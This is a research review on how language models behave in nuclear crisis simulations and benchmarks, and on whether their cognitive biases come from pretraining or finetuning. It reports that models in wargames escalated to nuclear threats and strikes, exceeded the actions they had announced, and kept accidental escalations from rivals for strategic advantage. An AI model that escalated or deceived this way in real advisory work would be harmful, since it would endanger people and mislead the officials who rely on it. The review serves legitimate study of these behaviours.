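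GPT-5.2's predictions could be too low on average even without wishful thinking, because the steps at the top of the ladder are many more points apart than the lower ones. Suppose a rival chooses a major conventional operation (80) nine times in ten and a strategic nuclear threat (850) the other time. A forecaster who always predicts the conventional operation is right 90 percent of the time, but the predictions are 77 points too low on average. It would be fairer to ask the model for the probability of each step and check whether its answers are calibrated.

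The models made some of their worst errors just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and predicted no more than a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons because it feared Gemini's larger arsenal, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

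Gemini's explanation resembles one of Kahneman and Renshon's examples, in which a government attributes a distrusted rival's restraint to the rival's circumstances. But GPT-5.2 had been restrained for most of that game, so it was reasonable to expect that restraint to continue.

The models also rated their own abilities. Payne considers GPT-5.2's self-assessments accurate, but he supports this with quoted passages rather than by comparing its ratings with its results. In one game, Claude wrote that its analytical approach might make it overconfident about controlling nuclear escalation, and on the same turn it escalated to a strategic threat. Recognizing this possible bias didn't make it more cautious, although caution might have been the worse choice under the game's rules.

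None of this measures mutual optimism, because Payne, unlike Prasad and Nguyen in their debates, did not ask the models for their chances of winning. A model can underestimate a rival's next move and still have a realistic view of who will win.

### Accidents and intentions

When a model chose a nuclear step, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a higher one. Only the side whose step was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and rivals interpreted them as deliberate. Payne calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error.

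However, rivals were usually right to blame intent. Claude went further than it had announced in 60 percent of its actions above 500 points. If a tenth of those actions were accidents, accidents would account for at most a sixth of the cases where Claude exceeded its announcement. To find a bias, an experimenter would have to ask rivals how likely a particular action was to have been an accident and compare their answers with the true rate.

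In Payne's game, each model received a record of its rival's behavior that normally covered the last five turns. Payne kept the most dramatic deceptions in the record for longer to imitate human memory, so some of the models' suspicion may come from the record and not from their own judgment.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Some described an advantage in staying silent. Claude, for example, wrote that its rival did not know about the accident and might think the escalation was planned. This is the opposite of the illusion of transparency, but the illusion was easy to avoid here because the rules made the accident private.

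### Fighting on and refusing to concede

Several of the most extreme choices came from models that were losing. When Claude played against itself, one copy was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It reasoned that it couldn't win with conventional forces, escalated to a strategic nuclear threat, and won. The other copy stopped 500 points lower on the escalation scale. This looks like risk-seeking in losses, but under the rules a side near defeat had almost nothing left to lose.

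Payne reports that when the models escalated and had information that they were losing, their actions averaged 411 to 415 points for Claude and Gemini and 318 for GPT-5.2. He gives no matching figures for when the models were ahead, so these averages do not show that losing made them take more risks.

Touchent compared losing with winning by giving nine models the same nine-round history and varying how much of a disputed resource each side held at the end. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 97 percent of trials when its side, Alpha, was far behind, 93 percent when the sides were level and 40 percent when Alpha was far ahead. Prospect theory also predicts that the losing side will take more risks, but a launch in this game guarantees a win, so it isn't a gamble. Alpha needs to launch to win only when it isn't ahead, so the pattern makes sense for a model that tends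 to avoid a nuclear strike when it can win without one.

A better test would make the gamble worse on average than the sure option. Suppose a losing side can accept a ceasefire that leaves it 30 percent of the territory, or launch an attack with a 20 percent chance of winning everything and an 80 percent chance of losing everything. The attack yields 20 percent of the territory on average, so a side that cares about expected territory should accept the ceasefire. But someone who regarded all the territory as their own would attack if their preferences fitted Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

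In Payne's simulations, the models made 658 decisions and never chose any of the ladder's eight conciliatory steps, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. They also rarely yielded to force. After a tactical nuclear strike, the rival backed down 14 percent of the time according to one passage in the paper and 18 percent according to another.

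Loss aversion would make a side reluctant to concede, but in this game even a model without it would have had little reason to concede. Conceding meant giving up territory for nothing in return, and it did not end the crisis unless the side surrendered completely. The prompts also included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect, encourage other challengers or destroy the regime.

### Models compared with students

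Payne had no human players for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities in four simulations. Three were of international crises, over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was of a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented one country or organization and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round.

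In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each choice had three to six options, so a model choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models resemble people at first and diverge as a crisis develops.

Some of the apparent divergence in the second round probably comes from the wildfire simulation, which had only one round and produced the highest agreement of the four. It therefore raised the first-round figures but not the second-round ones. Gemini, for example, matched the students on 34 of 63 choices in the first round, and the wildfire accounted for 18 of the 63. If Gemini matched the students on all 18, which is unlikely, it matched them on only 16 of the other 45, or 36 percent, barely above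 its second-round figure of 33 percent.

Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation alone does not distinguish them. Severity rose most for Gemini and Claude, and the students' increase was in the middle. The students were not experienced officials, and another group might have chosen differently in the same role. It is hard to say whether 54 percent agreement is low without knowing how often two groups of people agree.

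### Foreign-policy and nuclear benchmarks

Benchmarks lack the back-and-forth of a game but cover many more scenarios. Elbaum and Panter report that in 2025 Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, using 66,000 questions and answers about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or the United Kingdom.

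For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

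In the benchmark, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. Payne found nuclear use in almost every game, but a game offers dozens of chances to use a weapon. By one of his counts, models used nuclear weapons in 28 of the roughly 616 decisions that had a following turn, or 4 to 5 percent. That is still higher than the rate in the benchmark, whose scenarios had no territory score to reward escalation.

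Aggressiveness also varied with the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The two-option format may have exaggerated such refusals. When the researchers let models propose an alternative on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time offering to cooperate if certain conditions were met.

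Jensen and colleagues also tested whether models answered differently when a scenario added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. With these additions, the share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. This is not strictly a framing effect, because a threat to national survival is a new fact and may justify a stronger response.

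The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's 21 games were spread over seven scenarios and several pairings of models, so any single game may be a poor guide to what the same models would do if they played again.

### Separating the four explanations

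An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one feature at a time. The table lists a change that would test each of them.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like bias | Describe the same territory as lost or as gained | More fighting in the loss version |
| Goal set by the prompt | Remove the instruction to win | Less escalation |
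| Imitation of texts | Change the language or the country's name, but not its forces or the payoffs | Choices follow the language or name |
| Sound response to the payoffs | Make escalation unprofitable | Escalation stops |

Chupilkin's game comes closest to isolating the effect of payoffs, since the only thing the agents learned was when the game would end. Touchent's comparison of languages rules out payoffs as the explanation for the differences it found, because the rules and the goal were the same in each language. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of trials in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When Alpha was far ahead and the prompt was in English, the model launched in 93 percent of trials if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese.

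In Japanese, Claude often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had not raised. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims. If that explains the effect, the models learned restraint from their training texts. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and finetuning may work differently in different languages. The effect appeared only in the three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other five models launched in at least 68 percent of trials in every condition, perhaps because the prompt presented the decision as a game and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win.

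The country comparison in the nuclear benchmark is harder to interpret. In identical scenarios, models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. They may have been repeating what people write about North Korea, or reasoning correctly that a state with weaker conventional forces relies more on nuclear threats. Describing each state's forces and doctrine without naming the state would help distinguish these explanations.

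Payne's prompts assigned personalities as well as goals. He calls Gemini "The Madman" for cultivating an unpredictable image, and quotes it describing its own style as "intuitive with bravado". Those words come from the prompt's description of Beta's leader. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive behavior on both sides. This is a reasonable defense of the differences between models, but it does not show that Gemini would have described itself this way without the prompt.

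Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote both 2024 studies, has suggested a more specific form of the imitation explanation. Writing about international conflict dwells on escalation and neglects crises that ended quietly, so a model trained on it may treat escalation as the normal next step. In Rivera and colleagues' game, the only model without finetuning on human ratings, GPT-4-Base, escalated the most, which fits this idea. But a model without that finetuning may follow instructions less reliably, which could also explain the result.

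Researchers could use forecasts to test Schneider's suggestion without retraining a model. Political scientists keep records of international crises, including many obscure ones. An experimenter could describe how each crisis began, remove the names and dates, and ask models for the chance that it led to fighting. If Schneider is right, their estimates should be higher than the actual rate. Nemkova's forecasting test does not show whether she is right, because its errors went in both directions. A more direct test would be to add accounts of quiet crises to a model's training text and see whether the model escalated less.

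### A crisis game that changes only the bias

None of these simulations changed the framing, an irrelevant number or the losses already suffered while keeping everything else the same. Payne's 2025 stories, which included a maritime crisis described as either a loss or a gain, came closest to isolating the effect of framing, but they also changed how legitimate the state's claim was.

A suitable game would start from a bargaining range. Suppose two models, A and B, negotiate over 100 villages, and either can end the talks by going to war. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes all the villages, and fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10 villages. The prompt asks each model to maximize its expected payoff, which is the number of villages it ends up with minus its costs. Any treaty that gives A between 50 and 70 villages is better for both models than war.

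To test framing, the experimenter could give B control of all the villages and describe a treaty to A either as recovering 60 of them or as giving up its claim to 40. To test anchoring, the experimenter could first show each model a random generator producing a number, then ask whether the model's chance of winning was above or below that number. To test sunk costs, the experimenter could compare a version in which both sides had spent nothing on earlier fighting with one in which both had spent 30, keeping forces and future costs the same. The experimenter would record how often war broke out, the smallest share each side would accept, and each side's estimate of its chance of winning.

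The same game could test the other explanations. If the experimenter raises the losses from war, a model that responds to payoffs should settle for less. If a model fights just as often, something else explains its choices, and the experimenter could then present the dispute as a division of money, with the same odds but no military setting. A model that fought over villages but settled over money would probably be responding to the story of war.

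Such an experiment would need about 300 games of each version to detect a rise in wars from 20 to 30 percent of games. The games should cover several disputes so that the result does not depend on one story. People would also have to play a sample of the same games, because a model that fights more often in the loss version may still be less affected by the wording than a person would be.

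## Whether the biases come from training on human text

The village game at the end of the last section could show that a bias makes models fight, but not where the bias came from. Developers pretrain their models on much the same kinds of text, so if a bias comes from that text, models from rival companies probably share it, and a government could not avoid it by switching suppliers. If the bias comes from one company's finetuning, that company may be able to remove it by changing its methods.

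The argument that models inherit biases from people has four steps. People's writing must contain the bias, pretraining must reproduce it, later training must not remove it, and the model must show it in a conflict. The last step is necessary because a bias that affects only answers about advertising budgets would not prevent a settlement.

If one of these steps fails, a model could still have the bias for another reason. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a research survey, describes two other sources. Finetuning on human ratings can pass on the raters' biases, and the design of language models makes them sensitive to the order of information, whatever text they learn from.

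### What human writing contains

Researchers usually assume that human writing contains the biases. Huang and colleagues, for example, assert this without measuring it. Payne points to sayings: "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" is advice to take a sure gain over a larger uncertain one, and "what we have, we hold" resembles the endowment effect. But English speakers also say "nothing ventured, nothing gained", which encourages taking risks, and "don't throw good money after bad", which is a warning against the sunk-cost fallacy.

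Human writing also contains corrections of these biases. Textbooks and articles that present the Asian disease problem usually explain that its two descriptions are equivalent, so a model's training text probably includes the error, the statement that people make it, and the right answer. The model may reproduce any of these, depending on what the prompt resembles, and recognizing the puzzle doesn't always help it avoid the error. When Bose named the framing effect in the prompt, the gap between the gain and loss versions widened, perhaps because the model reproduced what textbooks say people do.

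### Before and after finetuning

One way to look for inherited biases is to test a model before its developers finetune it. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) did this for three biases, including the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure gain. In the control question, the model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80 percent chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The larger prize is worth more on average in both questions, but people tend to switch to the smaller one when it is certain. The bias score is the model's rate of choosing the smaller prize in the treatment question minus its rate in the control question.

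| Pretrained model | Score | Finetuned version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | 0.00 | DaVinci-003 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | Flan-T5 | 0.17 |

The increase for T5 was not statistically significant, but the other two increases were. DaVinci-002, an intermediate version of GPT-3 that was not trained on human ratings, scored 0.24, so training on those ratings may have strengthened the bias further.

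Pretraining may still copy human biases, even though the pretrained models showed almost none. A pretrained model is built to continue text, and it may be bad at answering questions. In another of the tests, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, and a model that ignores the options can't show a bias in how it compares them.

One result suggests that the pretrained Mistral already had a bias that the test didn't detect. When the researchers first showed it some unrelated questions with answers, as examples of the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the finetuned version's score without examples. But the other pretrained models still scored low.

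*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives clearer evidence that finetuning can reveal a bias without teaching it. It studies a different error, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Most pretrained models already followed such hints in plain text. Finetuning one on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none containing a hint, made it follow hints in a chat as well.

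### Swapping the finetuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had finetuned them on different public datasets. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers finetuned each pretrained model on each dataset separately, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

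A model's 32 scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. If finetuning data determine the biases, models that share a dataset should form a group. If pretraining determines them, models that share a pretrained model should. A standard measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

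Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
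|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By finetuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By an algorithm that looks for clusters | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping the models by the pretrained model they started from fitted better every time than grouping them by finetuning data. It also did at least as well as a clustering algorithm that used no information about how the models had been trained. With one score per bias, grouping by finetuning data was not significantly better than chance.

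The last column comes from six models that other developers finetuned independently. It supports the main result but can't confirm it statistically. There are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

Models that shared a pretrained model were also only 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 percent for models that shared finetuning data. Scores varied with the random seed too. After finetuning on Tulu-2, OLMo's framing score was 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60 across three seeds.

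The average scores for individual biases are more mixed. Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within about 0.09 of zero as indistinguishable from no bias.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
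| Optimism | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Framing and anchoring follow the pretrained model. Loss aversion seems to follow the finetuning data, but that pattern may not be real, because OLMo's developers had also finetuned it on Tulu-2 and their version scored −0.02 for loss aversion. The escalation and optimism scores are so close to zero in all four columns that there is hardly any bias to trace.

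The framing result is less secure than it looks. OLMo's framing effect is about four times T5's in the table, but T5's is larger, at 0.44 against 0.35, in the versions their developers finetuned. This may be because Itzhak and colleagues used a method that takes less compute and leaves the pretrained model's internal numbers fixed, training only a smaller set added to them. They also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Lighter finetuning could make pretraining seem more important than it is. The six Llama 2 and Mistral models had full finetuning and still grouped by pretrained model, which is somewhat reassuring, but all the models tested are small and old by current standards.

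### A bias from pretraining may not be a human one

Cross-tuning can show which stage of training a bias comes from, but not which texts caused it, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they were trained on. Pretraining the same model on different collections of text would be a more direct test, but Itzhak and colleagues judged it too expensive.

Their results also include a bias that seems to come from pretraining and is the reverse of the human one. People accept a valid argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. Flan-T5 did too, scoring 0.50, but the OLMo developers' version scored −0.32, meaning it accepted valid arguments less often when the conclusions were believable than when they were about invented objects. Swapping the datasets did not change the direction of the bias in either model, although T5's scores fell to about 0.1.

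Both models learned from human writing, so if pretraining simply copied people's errors, both should have erred in the same direction as people. A fully rational model would have scored zero. The reversed framing and escalation scores that Kraishan reports would raise the same problem, if their signs are right.

A model can also resemble people for reasons unrelated to human error. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, on moves that had just failed. Before any finetuning, a record of the failure made the model more likely to repeat the move, with each piece of the move's text becoming about 1.7 times as probable on average. The model seems to have been copying recent text, as with the failed tool calls described earlier, though the result looks like escalation of commitment. Nearly all of the effect came from having the move in the prompt, and the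 message that it had failed added almost nothing.

Language models may not need training on accounts of human choices to acquire these biases. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that models trained on arithmetic can learn to predict which gambles people choose.

### Copying loss aversion from a prompt

Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih, who wrote *Mimicry without understanding*, examined copying directly by describing human behavior in the prompt and checking whether a model adopted it. They used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 separate sessions for each version. (Yechiam is also one of the critics who argue that people are barely loss-averse.)

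In one experiment, the models read the results of an invented study of six coin-toss bets, each of which could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Some sessions described people who avoided losses, and others described people who gambled even when the possible loss equaled the gain. The models then made the same six choices. Qwen's average lambda was 1.74 after the first description and between 0.93 and 0.94 after the second. A model that followed the majority on each bet, and accepted the one on which people were evenly split, would get 1.75 and 0.93, so Qwen seems to have copied the majority almost exactly. GPT-4o's average changed much less, from 1.22–1.26 to 1.07.

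The quality of the evidence made little difference for either model. The effect was about the same whether the invented study had 10,583 participants or 43.

In another experiment, the models read a real meta-analysis before they chose. GPT-4o read the full paper, and the other models read only the abstract. The papers present loss aversion as a bias. The third column of the table shows the lambda that the researchers' method would produce for an agent that applied the paper's loss-aversion figure to every bet.

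| Text in the prompt | Lambda reported for people | Expected if applied exactly | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, abstract | 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Brown and colleagues, full paper | 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.52 | not tested |
| Yechiam and Zeif, abstract | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, full paper | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.08 | not tested |

The models' choices showed stronger loss aversion when the paper reported stronger loss aversion, and Walasek and colleagues' estimate of 1.31 produced intermediate results. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

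However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model given this instruction could reasonably treat the statement that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains as a rule to follow. GPT-4o's choices after reading the abstract are close to what that rule implies. The invented study came without this instruction, so it is a better test of copying, and GPT-4o copied it only weakly.

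Copying from a prompt is also different from learning in training. A prompt doesn't change the model's internal numbers, and its influence ends with the conversation. In pretraining, a paper on loss aversion is a tiny part of the text, which also includes criticism of the idea and explanations of expected value. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly described loss aversion many times, yet without a paper in the prompt its lambda was only 1.09. If descriptions of the bias in the training text were enough to produce it, lambda should have been much higher.

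The experiments may matter more for how governments use models than for where biases come from. A side with a lambda above 1.5 refuses the missile exchange in the first section. If GPT-4o treated missiles like small bets, it would accept the exchange with its lambda of 1.09 but refuse it after reading Brown and colleagues' abstract. A model that advises a government would probably receive histories and briefings about how leaders behaved in earlier crises, and it might copy their mistakes. One precaution is to have the model consider its options together. When GPT-4o answered all six bets at once, the description of other people's behavior affected only the bet with an equal gain and loss.

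### What later training changes

Current models get much more training after pretraining than the models in the cross-tuning experiment did. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that human raters score highly or that pass an automatic check. If the score depends on calculating correctly or choosing profitably, this training should weaken biases that lose money.

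Overall, the training that follows pretraining seems to make models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability models gave to the participants' actual responses. Pretrained models predicted people better than their finetuned versions did in almost every comparison. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small. Tests of reasoning showed some of the largest gaps, and the researchers suggest that training for correct answers replaces human habits of judgment that models learned in pretraining.

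Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar pattern in tasks closer to diplomacy. They compared 120 pretrained models with finetuned counterparts on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. The pretrained model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 on a game in which two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value with delay. The finetuned models did better on simple lotteries, on single-round games and in the first round of longer games. This suggests that pretraining captures how people react to an opponent's earlier moves, for instance by retaliating, and that finetuning weakens this.

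Both experiments measured how well a model predicts what people do, which may be weak evidence of what the model itself would choose. A historian can predict that a general will be overconfident without being overconfident herself. The results support the claim that pretraining captures human behavior, including its errors, but they don't show that a pretrained model would bargain like a person if it had something to gain.

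Ge and colleagues examined models' own choices, and their results limit the conclusion from cross-tuning. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think share a pretrained model, but Instruct handled risky choices like other conversational models, while Think came much closer to maximizing expected value. Training a model on a different set of general instructions may change its biases only a little, while training it to reason changes them a lot.

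Reinforcement learning may not have caused the difference between the two versions. Ge and colleagues tested the Olmo models after each stage of finetuning and found that training did not systematically affect preferences or checkable answers. They suggest that the two versions diverged at the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Those examples may have come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning could still have had an indirect effect.

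Other studies found that later stages of training can strengthen some biases and weaken others. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the final stage of reinforcement learning made models follow misleading hints more strongly in almost every comparison. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, training on preferences removed most of the model's tendency to repeat a failed move, but imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that standard formulas for choice under risk fit models finetuned on instructions, but that none of the formulas tested fit pretrained models or models trained on human ratings.

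Raters' biases can enter a language model through a reward model, which developers train on human ratings and then use to score answers during reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating which ratings are likely to be biased and giving them less weight.

Reward models also inherit preferences from their pretrained base models. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), those built on Llama favor words about agency, while those built on Gemma favor words about communion, or connection with others. In one pair of models, a large gap remained after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These are differences in values rather than errors of judgment, but they show that a tendency from pretraining can survive extensive later training.

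Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk on purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models on constitutions, which are written descriptions of the character a model should have. This shifted the models' attitudes to risk much more than the simpler methods it tested. A state could presumably use the same technique to make its negotiating agent more willing to gamble.

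### Biases without evolution or emotion

Some psychologists explain loss aversion by evolution. For an animal close to starvation, losing a day's food may be fatal, while finding an extra day's food is only useful. Others explain it by emotions such as fear. These theories explain why people have the bias. A language model needs only the text those people have written to acquire it, even though the model has no such ancestry and nobody has shown that it feels anything. Payne hypothesizes that language itself captures judgments that were adaptive for humans, so models acquire the bias along with the language.

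If a bias exists only as a pattern in language, it should depend heavily on how a problem is worded and weaken when the problem is stated with little of the usual language. The evidence partly fits this prediction. The framing effect in Payne's border dispute shrank in French, and most recent models show little loss aversion on bare gambles. Payne's mathematical versions of the dispute are weaker evidence, because in them he told the models how to value the outcomes. But as Payne points out, framing effects depend on context in people too, so sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself prove that a bias is purely linguistic.

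Comparing how models describe feelings with what they choose gives a more distinctive clue. If fear of losing caused a model's choices, its ratings of how a loss would feel should predict them. Most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested rated the feelings from small gains as stronger than those from equal losses, but their choices did not follow these ratings. This suggests that a model learns how people talk about losses separately from how to make choices involving them.

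Overconfidence could also persist in models even if it doesn't serve its supposed evolutionary purpose of intimidating rivals. The models that debated each other grew more confident even when their opponents could not see their confidence estimates. This may be because advocates rarely admit that they expect to lose in the human text the models were trained on.

In a crisis, a leader's fear may grow as the danger becomes more real, however officials describe it. If a model's bias depends on wording, it might not grow with the stakes, but an adversary could trigger it by choosing its words carefully.

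### Whether a conflict would bring them out

There is the least evidence for the claim that conflict brings out inherited biases. The cross-tuning experiment relied mainly on management scenarios, and the mimicry experiments on small bets. Payne's military stories come closest to testing the claim, but they differed in more than wording, and he tried them only on finetuned models. Schneider suggests that models might also learn escalation directly from writing about war, without having any of the biases Kahneman and Renshon list.

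Researchers could test this with an open model such as OLMo, whose developers have published its training data and versions from several stages of training. They could run the village game on the pretrained model and after each stage of finetuning, describing the treaty as a gain in some games and as a loss in others. A pretrained model might not follow the rules reliably, so they would have to present the game as a transcript for it to continue, as Binz and colleagues did with psychology experiments. If the loss version led to more wars at every stage, the bias would probably come from pretraining. To find out whether human writing caused it, they would have to train copies of the pretrained model further on different texts, such as memoirs by leaders who refused to give up territory or accounts of successful compromises, and see whether the effect of the wording changed.
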